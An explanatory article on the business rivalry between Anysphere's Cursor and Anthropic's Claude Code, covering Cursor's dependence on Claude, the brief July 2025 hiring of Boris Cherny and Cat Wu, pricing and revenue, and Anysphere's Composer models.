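# Cursor and Claude Code: the rivalry between Anysphere and Anthropic, and the two-week hiring of Boris Cherny and Cat Wu

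## The two companies, their products and how Cursor came to run on Claude

Cursor and Claude Code are competing programs that use artificial intelligence to write and change software. Anysphere, a San Francisco startup, released Cursor in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, released Claude Code in February 2025. By then Cursor ran largely on Claude, so Anthropic was now competing for the customers of a company it supplied. In July 2025 Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, who led Claude Code, left Anthropic to join Anysphere, then returned about two weeks later. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, according to Anysphere's announcement, Cursor (2026). On 30 November 2026 SpaceX renamed the Cursor app Grok Build.

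### One failing test, fixed twice

Developers do most of their work in a code editor, a program for reading, writing and testing code. A fuller editor, with the file list, the text and the testing tools in one window, is called an integrated development environment, or IDE.

In an invented example, an online shop ships orders of $50 or more for free. A developer has written a function that decides whether an order qualifies, and a test, which is a few lines of code that run the function on an order of exactly $50 and check that it qualifies. The test fails because the developer typed "more than 50" instead of "50 or more", so the function rejects the order.

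In 2024, the developer would typically run the test in Cursor, read the error message, open the right file and find the faulty line. As they started to retype the condition, Cursor would send the surrounding code to an AI model and show the model's guess at the finished line in gray, which they could accept by pressing Tab. They could instead select the whole function, ask for a correction in plain English and review the change Cursor proposed. Then they would run the test again. The AI saved some typing and maybe some thought, but the developer chose where to look and checked that the fix worked.

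Claude runs in a data center, not on the developer's computer. Cursor reaches it through an API, a paid connection that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The model's owner usually charges by the amount of text sent to the model and the amount it produces. Anysphere pays these charges and charges its own users for Cursor.

The first version of Claude Code ran in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands, and had no editor. The developer types something like "the free-shipping test fails, fix it". Claude Code sends that sentence to Claude, along with a list of things the program can do on the computer: read a file, edit a file, run a command. Claude only produces text, so it replies with a request to run the tests, and Claude Code runs them and sends back the output. In its next three replies, Claude asks for the contents of the file, specifies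 an edit, and asks for the tests again. Claude Code carries out each step. The tests pass, and Claude writes a short report.

That loop makes Claude Code a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task by itself and checks the result. It also uses the model far more than code completion does. Completing one line takes one request, while the agent needed five to fix a trivial bug, and each request has to include the history of the earlier ones.

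Cursor and Claude Code were never entirely different. Anysphere added agent features to Cursor during 2024, according to *Cursor's crossroads*, Garfinkle's (2026) profile of the company for Fortune. But Cursor had become known for code completion.

### Anysphere and Anthropic

Michael Truell, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark, classmates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded Anysphere in 2022. Garfinkle dates the founding to early that year, some months before ChatGPT appeared. The four had noticed that models improved with more data and computing power, and that the results looked good enough to sell. Truell, the chief executive, says work on Cursor itself began at the end of 2022. Anysphere released it in March 2023.

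Cursor is a "fork" of VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor, according to Contrary Research's *Cursor*. Anysphere copied the code and developed the copy separately. GitHub Copilot, the best-known AI coding assistant of the time and also a Microsoft product, worked as an add-on inside other editors. Truell told Garfinkle that Anysphere wanted its own program because it needed to be able to edit anything on the screen and lead the developer from one change to the next.

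Cursor gained users quickly. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, a Business Insider profile (Goel and Rollet, 2026), reports that it reached $1 million in recurring revenue within the first 12 months and had more than 40,000 customers in 2024. In June 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $60 million investment.

Anthropic is a year older than Anysphere. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its legal name as "Anthropic, PBC", for public benefit corporation, a company whose charter sets a public purpose beside profit. It trains the Claude models and sells access to them to people who chat with Claude and, through the API, to companies that build on it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic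 Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts its annualized revenue (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year) at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December. Cursor switched to Claude partway through that year.

### The move to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Cursor started out on other models before switching to Claude. OpenAI's Startup Fund was among Anysphere's first investors, and Garfinkle describes a product that used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, Truell says the early team used "some other models by default", without naming them. Then a couple of people at Anysphere compared the available models in depth.

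Anysphere began with offline evaluations, which score each model's answers to a fixed set of problems without involving users. Its staff also worked with the models day to day, and the company ran A/B tests to compare how groups of users fared with different models. Truell says the testers were surprised and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, was a "big jump". Anysphere moved to it quickly.

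Anthropic published this interview to promote Claude, and Truell gives no scores in it, so the size of the gap is unknown. The choice still looks sound. A model can do well on a fixed set of problems and still annoy people who work with it, and the A/B tests would have shown that. GitHub also adopted the same model, even though its parent Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI. It began adding Claude to Copilot in 2024 and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet available to all Copilot users, according to 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, an article about Anthropic's prospectus in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

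Cursor came to rely more on Claude as later models were released. Truell counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 as big steps too. They wrote cleaner code and were more pleasant to work with, but he valued them most because they could take on whole tasks, where earlier models had answered questions. He also singles out prompt caching, a feature that lets Anthropic's API reuse its processing of text a developer's software has already sent. This helps a lot when an agent resends its whole history at every step.

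### How much of Anthropic's revenue came from Cursor

All this traffic made Cursor a very large customer. Goel and Rollet report that "at one point in its early days" Cursor accounted for roughly 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but they do not give the month or year. The figure comes from only one unnamed employee "familiar with the numbers", apparently on Cursor's side. Anysphere declined to comment for the article, which appeared in June 2026, and Anthropic did not respond.

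It is hard to find a period that would fit. 程, relaying Reuters, gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion, 12 times the year before, which puts 2024 at about $380 million. The same article cites an earlier report by The Information from the time when Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached about $4 billion, around the middle of 2025. Against those totals, a 40 percent share would have looked like this:

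| Period | Anthropic's revenue | 40 percent of it | Cursor's own revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | about $380 million | about $150 million | under $100 million annualized all year |
| December 2024 | $1 billion annualized | $400 million | about $100 million annualized (January 2025) |
| Mid-2025 | about $4 billion annualized | $1.6 billion | about $500 million annualized |

In each row, Anysphere would have had to pay Anthropic well over its own total sales. Startups do spend investors' money to grow, but one person's word is weak evidence for a gap of three or four times revenue. The claim doesn't fit early 2024 either. Anthropic was then small enough for one customer to dominate its revenue, but 40 percent would still have been about $35 million a year, and Cursor had not yet moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

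The claim is probably wrong if it refers to Anthropic's total revenue. The employee may have meant something narrower, such as revenue from coding companies alone or from a single unusual month. The evidence for a smaller share is better. The Information reported that Anthropic's two largest customers brought in about $1.2 billion between them, or 30 percent of the annualized total. The prospectus, as 程 describes it, puts two unnamed customers at 12 percent each for the whole of 2025. Some investors guessed that the two in the earlier report were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*, from August 2025, also treated those two as the companies Anthropic depended on. If the guess is right, Cursor brought in roughly an eighth of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, which is still unusually large for one startup and more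 than enough to make Anthropic careful about losing it.

### A prototype in a terminal

Truell told Anthropic that much of the ability to take on whole tasks now comes from the models themselves. That is a little awkward for his company, Anysphere, because it sells the program around the model. If the model can find the file, fix it and run the test, someone else can build a much simpler program around it and get much of the same result. Boris Cherny had discovered this by accident at Anthropic in the autumn of 2024.

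Cherny, the creator of Claude Code and its engineering lead, joined Anthropic that September after five years as a principal engineer at Meta. He worked on a tiny team for experimental products. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalls that Anthropic was not sure it wanted to build products at all, but that any product it did build had to involve coding, because a coding product would help the company train better coding models and study safety. The coding tools then on sale were all editors or editor add-ons, and Cherny thought the models could already do things that no product let them do.

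He had never used Anthropic's API, so he wrote a small chat program to learn it. He ran it in the terminal so he wouldn't have to design an interface. He then wanted to try "tool use", the feature that lets a model trigger actions in other software. In an interview on the podcast Light Cone, transcribed by Versolexis, Cherny says he first connected a tool for running commands on the computer, simply because that was the example in Anthropic's documentation. He asked Claude what music he was listening to. Claude looked up the song in his music player by writing a short program in AppleScript, a language Cherny does not know. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also won over the team at Anysphere.

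Cherny's post about the prototype on Anthropic's internal Slack got only two reactions, but his colleagues soon began using it. He gave it to his own team after about two days, and the next morning he found the engineer across from him writing code with it. Platformer reports that 20 percent of Anthropic's engineers used the first company-wide version on the day he released it. At a review in November or December 2024, before the public launch, Dario Amodei looked at the chart of daily users and asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it. Cherny said he had only posted about it and engineers were telling each other.

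The enthusiasm is a little odd, because Cherny says the program was not yet very good at programming. He used it to run routine commands, such as those for Git, which records changes to code. The first real coding he remembers using it for was writing tests, where mistakes do less harm. Even in February 2025, it wrote only perhaps 10 percent of his code. He says Anthropic was building for the model it expected to have six months later. That is an easier bet for a company that trains its own models than for one that uses another company's.

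Cherny gave this account as the head of a product that had succeeded, and people in that position tend to remember lucky accidents. Still, nothing in it suggests that Anthropic set out to copy Cursor. The Light Cone hosts asked him whether the rise of Cursor and Windsurf, another AI code editor, had pressured him to build an editor too. He said it had not, because the team did not yet know what it wanted to build.

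Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025 as a "research preview", a label for products that a company considers unfinished. It had privately described the product to Anysphere's leaders as more of a research effort than a major commercial push, according to a person who spoke to Goel and Rollet. Cat Wu was the product manager. Cherny told Platformer that Wu also wrote code, as did everyone else on the team.

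Garfinkle writes that developers outside Anthropic were slow to adopt Claude Code at first. They were more excited about Cursor, whose annualized revenue reached $500 million in May 2025. On 5 June Anysphere confirmed that investors led by Thrive Capital had put in $900 million at a valuation of $9.9 billion. But in May Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, two models much better suited to working as agents, and demand for Claude Code began to climb. Anysphere could offer the same models in Cursor, but it had to buy them from Anthropic, its competitor.

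## July 2025: Cherny and Wu join Anysphere and return to Anthropic

On Tuesday 1 July 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anysphere had hired the two leaders of Claude Code, Cherny as chief architect and head of engineering and Wu as head of product. Cherny started that week, according to Investing.com's summary of the story, *Anysphere hires Anthropic’s Claude Code leaders amid AI talent race* (2025). In *Sources*, Mascarenhas (2025) reported for The Information that both were back at Anthropic by 16 July. If Cherny started on Monday 30 June, he was at Anysphere for at most 16 days.

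The move to Anysphere was better sourced than the return to Anthropic. Cherny told The Information that he and Wu would work on "agent-like" features and other products at Anysphere, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. News of the return came from unnamed sources, and neither company seems to have announced it. The return certainly happened, because Cherny has discussed it in public and both he and Wu have worked at Anthropic since. The reason for it is much less clear, as only Cherny appears to have given one, seven months later.

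### What Anysphere stood to gain

Cursor was still best known for code completion, and Cherny and Wu had just spent months learning which tools to give a coding agent, how often it should ask the developer for permission, and what to do when it gets stuck. Investing.com described their new job as building features that automate complex, multi-step tasks, which is roughly what Claude Code did.

Cherny was an odd recruit for a company that sold a code editor. In May 2025, at Anthropic's first developer conference, he predicted that programmers might not need an IDE by the end of the year. He remembers the room gasping. About six weeks later, he went to work for the maker of one of the most popular IDEs in the world. Anysphere may also have expected programmers to move from editors to agents, and wanted someone to lead the change. This is a guess, but the "agent-like" features support it.

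Technology companies often hire from competitors, but Anthropic was also Anysphere's main supplier, and both summaries of The Information's story give that as the reason the news mattered. Anthropic could have badly hurt Cursor by cutting off access to its models, as it had done to Windsurf weeks earlier. But Cursor was one of Anthropic's largest customers, so a fight would have been expensive for both.

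Anysphere hired two individuals rather than buying a company or making one of the hybrid deals that were common that summer. To hire Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI as part of the arrangement. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and another startup, Cognition, then bought the rest of Windsurf, as TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) recounts. In deals like these, the buyer still has its shares or license if the people later quit.

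Nobody reported that Anysphere had bought any assets from Anthropic, which kept the Claude Code software, the rest of the team and the models. Cherny and Wu could bring their experience to Anysphere, but not Anthropic's trade secrets. They were also free to leave, because California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When they left, Anysphere had gained very little from hiring them.

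The hire initially looked like a coup for Anysphere, and in July The Information's newsletter on business uses of AI opened with it as a sign that competition in AI coding was intensifying. Mascarenhas then called the pair's return to Anthropic "a surprising reversal". A post on Cursor's own forum also reported the news, beginning *Anthropic hired back Boris Cherny and Cat Wu*.

### Cherny's explanation

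In February 2026 Cherny appeared on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast for product managers. The episode page, *Head of Claude Code* on Lenny's Newsletter, lists his brief departure from Anthropic among the topics. Rachitsky opened the interview with it, saying he had never heard the real story.

Cherny called it his fastest job change ever. In the transcript by Versolexis, he said he joined because he was a big fan of Cursor and the team had impressed him. He thought they had seen where AI coding was going before most people did. But as soon as he arrived, he began to realize he missed Anthropic's mission, which he summed up as "It's all about safety." He said he needs a mission like that to be happy, and that building a great product, though exciting, did not make up for lacking one.

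Cherny's claim that he admired Cursor is easy to believe. He says that in May 2025 Claude Code wrote perhaps 30 percent of his code and he still used Cursor for most of it. His percentages are rough (he puts the figure for February 2025 at 20 percent here and at 10 percent on Light Cone), but it would be strange for the creator of Claude Code to invent this. He also had no obvious reason to praise a competitor's team in 2026 unless he meant it.

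The part about safety is harder to check. It fits Cherny's reason for first joining Anthropic, which was also the mission, but he gave both reasons in the same answer, so the match is weak evidence. A statement from 2024, before he had a departure to explain, would be much stronger.

Cherny has at least kept talking about the subject. On 23 September 2026 he spoke at the Computer History Museum in California, where the curator relayed questions from several well-known computer scientists. Leslie Lamport asked whether this technology could destroy civilization. According to *Boris Cherny at the Computer History Museum* (Ko, 2026), an audience member's account, Cherny explained why he takes the risks seriously and described practical precautions, such as having a second model review what an agent proposes to do. Alan Kay asked who is responsible if someone uses an AI product for hacking. Cherny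 admitted that he had no good answer and thought it needed people trained in law and ethics. He sounds like he cares about the question, though by then he had been back at Anthropic for more than a year.

The main reason for caution about this explanation is Cherny's job. By February 2026 he was a senior leader at Anthropic, which benefits when people hear that its staff come for the mission and can't stay away. If he had gone back for money, he could hardly have said so to a large audience of product managers. His explanation may be true, but he would probably have said something similar even if the mission was only part of the reason.

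The speed of the return is also a little puzzling, because Cherny knew before he accepted the job that Anysphere was not an AI safety company. He may have realized what he valued about Anthropic only after quitting. Two weeks would also have been enough time for him to receive a generous offer or look at Anysphere's accounts.

### Wu's public record

Cherny spoke only for himself, and Wu does not appear to have explained the move in public. The page for her April 2026 appearance on Rachitsky's podcast, Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else*, does not include Anysphere among the topics or in her biography. It does list Anthropic's "mission alignment" as a topic, but the claim there is that a shared mission helps people work together faster by removing the friction that slows large organizations, which doesn't explain why she came back.

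AI Engineer's *Cat Wu*, a biography published for a conference where Wu spoke, covers her career in some detail, from the data company Scale AI through the venture capital firm Index Ventures to Anthropic, but leaves out Anysphere. An unsigned profile, *Cat Wu (@_catwu)*, claims that she never discusses the move. The profile is based on 100 of her posts, 60 replies and two long interviews. The posts date from October 2025 to April 2026, so they cannot show what she wrote in July 2025, when people were talking about the move.

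Wu's silence means that the usual story, in which she and Cherny went back for the mission, relies on one person's account. They left and returned together, but they could have had different reasons. Her silence is not evidence of a hidden reason, since most people would rather not discuss a job they left after two weeks, especially when the former employer is both a competitor and a customer.

### Other possible reasons

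Anthropic may have offered them better terms, but no counteroffer or account of their pay from someone involved in the talks is public. Competition for AI staff was fierce. PYMNTS, citing federal visa filings, reported salaries of $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 employees at Anthropic and $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 at OpenAI. The filings predate Meta's hiring spree that summer and are not about Cherny or Wu in particular.

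Wu was a product manager when she left and later became head of product, the same title Anysphere had given her. The title could have been part of an offer to bring her back, or an ordinary promotion at a company whose coding product was growing very fast. The date of the change is not public. Wu had joined Anthropic in August 2024 and Cherny in September, so both left just short of a year. Many startups give employees none of their promised shares until they have worked a full year. If Anthropic had such a rule, they would have lost a lot by leaving in July, and a quick return might have restored their shares, though nothing public shows whether it did.

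They may also have missed working close to the people who train Claude. There is more evidence for this explanation, though it is indirect. In his first months at Anthropic, Cherny spent a month on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, because he wanted to understand the research. He told Rachitsky that anyone building AI products has to understand the model to do good work. Wu began on the team that connected Anthropic's researchers with customers. In autumn 2024, she used Claude Code to build practice tasks like those used in training so she could learn how training worked.

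Anysphere could not offer the same thing in July 2025. It could test Claude and send Anthropic feedback, but only as a customer. A year later, Wu told the programmer Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that Anthropic's product and research teams meet often to discuss what the next models should be able to do. Those meetings must be very useful to people who build a product around abilities that a model does not have yet. But neither Cherny nor Wu has said that this was why they returned, and Cherny did not mention it when Rachitsky asked him directly.

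A third possibility is that they came to doubt Anysphere's position. The Information wrote in mid-2025 that Cursor was rushing to end its reliance on Anthropic's models to improve its profit margins, which were "probably not great". According to *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, Anysphere executives had long feared relying too much on a single AI provider. A new head of engineering would soon have learned how much the company was paying for models.

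But Cherny and Wu already knew a lot about this problem before they signed. They had led the competing product at the supplier, and Cherny had publicly predicted that programmers would stop needing editors. If this worried them, they had reason to worry before they joined. This explanation would need evidence that they learned something new in those two weeks, such as an internal message or an account from a colleague at Anysphere. No such evidence is public, and Cherny still calls the team "awesome".

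In July 2025, Cursor was much more popular than Claude Code and Anysphere had no trouble raising money, so going back to Anthropic was not obviously the way to get rich. Claude Code's annualized revenue later rose from $1 billion in December 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026. The Information wrote in a spring 2026 profile of Cherny that Claude Code's growth "vindicates" his return. The product's later success shows that the decision turned out well for Cherny, but it is almost no evidence of why he made it.

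Of the three alternatives, missing the people who train the model seems the most plausible addition to the reason Cherny gives. Both could easily be true, since he describes shaping powerful AI as something one does at a company that builds it. The argument for money or doubts about Anysphere is mostly that such concerns often matter when people change jobs.

### Safety at a company accused of racing

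Some critics would say that the mission Cherny missed speeds up the AI race, because a sincere belief in safety helps Anthropic keep talented people. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

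Claude Code is a good example for the critics. Cherny told Rachitsky that output per engineer at Anthropic, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), had risen 200 percent. Some of those engineers build and train the next models. If the critics are right, Cherny went back because of safety and then helped Anthropic move faster toward what it warns about.

Anthropic has long argued that someone will build advanced models anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. Cherny makes a related case for Claude Code. He says Anthropic expected models to become good at coding, then at using tools, then at using a whole computer, and wanted to study safety along the way. When people use an agent for real work, the company that runs it can learn from its real failures. This is a decent argument for building Claude Code, but a weaker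 one for building it as fast as possible.

The dispute is about whether Anthropic's strategy is wise. Cherny could believe in the strategy and be wrong about it, so the dispute is not evidence about whether he was honest about his reasons. But "I missed the mission" should not settle anyone's opinion of Anthropic, because employees can be devoted to a company's purpose while outsiders disagree about whether the company serves it.

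### Their roles since the return

Cherny returned to Claude Code and became its head, the title Fortune (2026) used for him in January. In February 2026, he said he was submitting 10 to 30 pull requests a day, all written by Claude Code, and had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025.

Wu is head of product for Claude Code and product lead for Cowork, a more general agent for non-programmers that Anthropic launched in January 2026. She has also worked on Claude Tag, which puts a shared Claude agent into a team's Slack channels. Colleagues can instruct it together, or ask it to watch for bug reports and propose fixes without further prompting. In July 2026 she told Willison that an internal version was producing 65 percent of the pull requests that Anthropic's product engineers merged.

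## How the products compete on design and price

Cursor began as an editor that helped developers as they wrote a program, while Claude Code began as a tool that let them describe a task and wait for the result. Garfinkle compares Cursor to Tony Stark's Iron Man suit, and Claude Code to Stark's AI assistant wearing the suit for him. An editor is the better product when the model often makes mistakes, because the developer sees each change and can stop a bad one early, but watching the model work is mostly a waste of time once it is usually right.

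In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Boris Cherny said that Claude Code's share of his code rose from about 20 percent in February 2025 to 30 percent in May, when Cursor was still his main tool, and 100 percent in November. He had predicted the end of the IDE by extending this trend. Cherny is not a typical developer, since he created Claude Code. He still reads the code. Claude reviews every pull request at Anthropic, and a person then looks at nearly all of them.

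Anysphere's staff noticed the same change a few weeks later. QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, reports that employees tried Claude Opus 4.5 over the winter holidays and realized that developers no longer had to check every line. On 5 January 2026 they returned to a company meeting that featured a slide deck titled "War Time". Management warned that it might scrap projects and made building the best coding model the top priority.

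### How the designs converged

Cursor had agent features before Claude Code was on sale, so Cherny was being generous to Anthropic when he told Garfinkle that it "invented agentic coding as a thing". But most people still thought of Cursor as an editor, and Anysphere set out to change that. In August 2025 it released a version of Cursor's agent that runs in the terminal, as Claude Code does. Cursor 2.0, released that October, let a developer run several agents at once on separate copies of the code.

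In March 2026, Anysphere's president, Oskar Schulz, told Garfinkle that 95 percent of Cursor's users were "agent users". He didn't say how often they used the agent, so the figure may include people who mostly type their own code. Schulz also conceded that the IDE "isn't the right form factor anymore" when developers can produce ten times more code.

Anthropic moved in the other direction. Cherny had kept Claude Code in the terminal because the models were improving so quickly that he didn't think any other interface could keep up. He admits the terminal was "a little alien" to many people. Anthropic later added extensions for code editors and put Claude Code into its desktop and phone apps, its website, Slack and GitHub.

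The clearest remaining difference is the choice of models. Anthropic tunes Claude Code for Claude, while Cursor offers models from several companies. Anysphere is betting that large customers will pay for that choice, because the best model for coding can change within months.

Many developers use both products. All six developers and founders Garfinkle interviewed said they used some combination of Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other tools. At Speak, a language-learning company, 50 engineers use mostly Claude Code and some Codex. Its chief technology officer told Forbes that Cursor still helps with reviewing changes, but less and less. Customers who keep both products can still do most of their work in one and spend most of their money on it.

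### Flat plans and API prices

Model companies price their APIs by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens sent to the model and $20 per million tokens it produces.

An agent fixed the free-shipping bug in five requests. If each request sent 5,000 tokens, the input would cost 10 cents, and a thousand tokens of replies would add 2 cents. A new feature might take 100 requests that each resend 50,000 tokens of history. Those 5 million tokens would cost $20, and the replies would add about $1. Three such jobs a day for 20 working days would cost $1,260. Prompt caching would cut this a lot, but agents can still run up larger bills than code completion ever did.

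Anysphere gets such a bill whenever its users choose Claude. It can pass the cost on, or charge a fixed price and hope most users don't need much. Anthropic also sells flat monthly plans that include Claude Code up to a usage limit. Pro costs $20 a month, and Max costs $100 or $200. Garfinkle sums up the difference by saying that Anysphere pays retail for models that Anthropic gets wholesale.

Forbes reported the best-known example of the gap. In 2025, Anysphere estimated that a subscriber on Anthropic's $200 plan could use up to $2,000 of compute in a month, according to a person familiar with the analysis. By March 2026, a different person put the figure at about $5,000. A reseller that paid $5,000 and charged $200 would lose $4,800 a month on that customer. With a 30 percent discount from its supplier, it would still lose $3,300.

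Forbes does not say how these people measured compute. If the figures came from companies that buy models, they probably reflect API prices rather than Anthropic's costs. Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on those costs. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $26.3 billion from customers who pay by usage. If all that spending had gone on serving those customers, $5,000 of usage at API prices would cost Anthropic about $3,600. The real cost should be well below this, because the $18.8 billion also paid for training models and serving subscribers.

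Suppose, purely for illustration, that serving a customer costs Anthropic a quarter of the API price. The same $200 plan would then work out very differently for the two companies:

| One subscriber's monthly usage, at API prices | Reseller paying full API prices | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | gains $100 | gains $175 |
| $200 | breaks even | gains $150 |
| $800 | loses $600 | breaks even |
| $2,000 | loses $1,800 | loses $300 |
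| $5,000 | loses $4,800 | loses $1,050 |

Anthropic could lose money on its heaviest users and still profit from the plan if enough subscribers used less than $800 worth. A reseller would profit only if average usage were below $200. The $5,000 figure is a maximum, and average usage is not public.

This advantage matters most for individuals and small teams. Anthropic's self-service plan for larger companies starts at $20 per person per month, plus usage charged at API rates. A big company that uses Claude Code this way pays for tokens much as Anysphere does. Anysphere still has to add a margin, but for these customers it isn't competing with a flat $200 price.

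### Was Anthropic undercutting its customer?

"Anthropic is trying to drown out Cursor," an unnamed venture capitalist told Garfinkle. The article contains no direct reply from Anthropic, but Cherny says in it that he expects the market to be "winner-take-some, or a winner-take-most".

The investor is right that the plans put Anysphere in a bad position, but the evidence that Anthropic intended this is much weaker. OpenAI was also competing for these developers, and Anthropic would have had good reason to sell a generous plan even if Cursor had never existed. Forbes reports that Anysphere also subsidized users, losing money on consumer subscriptions and making money on business plans, though its subsidies appeared smaller than Anthropic's. Proving intent would require something like an internal document about Cursor's prices, and none is public.

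Whatever Anthropic's motive, Anysphere could not match a flat plan for heavy Claude users without large losses. It had to charge more or find cheaper models, and it did both.

### Anysphere's price changes

Cursor's $20 Pro plan originally included 500 requests a month. Counting requests made sense when each one was a fairly small job, but an agent can turn one instruction into a long and expensive task. In mid-2025 Anysphere switched to a limit based on metered usage. Some customers reached the new limit sooner than they expected and then found extra charges on their bills. In July, while Boris Cherny and Cat Wu were briefly at the company, Anysphere apologized for explaining the change badly, refunded the unexpected charges and promised to be clearer about prices.

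The dispute was partly about communication and partly about the cost of tokens. Anysphere also looked for another supplier. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Anysphere made it Cursor's default model in place of Claude Sonnet 4. In *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, an analysis for Sacra, Asplund put GPT-5's average cost at 40 to 45 percent of Sonnet 4's.

Large customers were affected by the change to usage-based billing later, when their contracts came up for renewal. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, cites several cases from The Information. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva both faced renewals about five times more expensive than the year before. An IT consulting firm had paid about $200,000 for 800 licenses in the year to May 2026. Anysphere asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage, then settled for $250,000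 after the firm resisted.

Such a large drop from the opening price suggests either that Anysphere badly wanted to keep the customer or that it never expected to get $1.5 million. If the first price was close to the cost of the models, Anysphere may have lost money at the final price.

Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said he might not renew because "I get a better deal with Claude Code." But the consulting firm is a poor example of a customer leaving to save money. After paying Anthropic almost nothing in 2025, it expected to pay at least $10 million in 2026, more than six times what it had refused to pay Anysphere. It was presumably getting far more work done with Claude, so the price of one license explains little about its choice.

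Anthropic's customers have complained about cost too. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that their bills surged after the company moved toward usage-based pricing. Constantin describes companies that avoid both products by using open-source harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent. Some cut their AI coding bills by as much as 97 percent. When SpaceX renamed Cursor in November 2026, it announced no change to prices or plans.

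### Composer

To reduce its costs in the longer term, Anysphere is developing Composer, its own series of coding models, which it launched with Cursor 2.0 in October 2025. The idea is that a smaller model trained specifically for coding, with data from Cursor's users, can compete with much larger general models. By March 2026, about 20 researchers were working on Composer, according to Forbes. Composer 1.5 had become the second most popular model in Cursor, and running it cost Anysphere much less than buying access to Anthropic's large models.

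Users did not necessarily get the savings. Composer 1.5 cost them $3.50 per million input tokens, twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in Cursor. Anysphere may have needed the money to pay for training or to cover losses on other models.

Composer 2 followed in March 2026. Garfinkle reports that Composer beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks, and Composer 2 came in behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but was very cheap for its quality. Anysphere did not mention in its announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, so other developers can download it and train it further. Users on X discovered the connection within a week. Anysphere confirmed it, and its cofounder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

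The secrecy had little point, because Forbes had reported earlier that month that Anysphere built its Composer models on Chinese open models, including Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Anysphere, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 went into the base model, and that Anysphere's own training accounted for the rest. This shows that Anysphere did more than rename Kimi, but not that three-quarters of the model's ability came from Anysphere, because the first stage of training supplies much of a model's general knowledge of language and code.

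Composer 2.5 also uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. Anysphere therefore still needs another company's base model, but its position is better than with Claude because Moonshot cannot raise the per-token price of a model that Anysphere runs itself. Moonshot could stop releasing new models openly, and Anysphere would then have to find another base model or pay to train one from scratch.

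### Revenue and the claim that "Cursor is dead"

The claim spread on social media in February 2026, after Valon, a mortgage-servicing startup, stopped using Cursor. More than 90 of its employees canceled their subscriptions and switched to Claude Code, which they used to fix bugs and move data between systems. The investor Jerry Murdoch then said on a podcast that most of the companies he had mentioned considered Cursor "obsolete today".

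Valon's departure was a bad sign for Cursor but cost it little revenue. Even at $200 a month each, 90 subscriptions come to $216,000 a year, or about 0.01 percent of Cursor's annualized revenue at the time, which had just doubled in three months to more than $2 billion. Claude Code had grown faster: Anthropic announced in February that its annualized revenue from the product was over $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year (quoted in Willison 2026).

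The public figures for the two products since early 2025 are patchy:

| Date | Claude Code, annualized revenue | Cursor, annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2025 | about $17.5 million in April (Sacra's estimate) | $500 million in May |
| July 2025 | $400 million (Sacra's estimate) | no figure |
| October to December 2025 | $1 billion in December | $1 billion in October |
| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | over $2 billion |
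| May 2026 | no figure | $3 billion (Bloomberg) or $4 billion (Sacra's estimate) |
| 14 August to 30 September 2026 | no figure | about $4.6 billion |
| November 2026 | part of $24 billion, shared with Codex (Menlo Ventures' estimate) | no figure |

The $4.6 billion is based on SpaceX's results. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that Cursor added $608 million in revenue from 14 August, when the purchase was completed, to the end of September. Over 48 days, that is $12.7 million a day, or $4.6 billion a year. It is the best figure for Cursor because it is based on revenue that a listed company reported for a known period. The earlier numbers mostly come from investors, unnamed sources or Anysphere.

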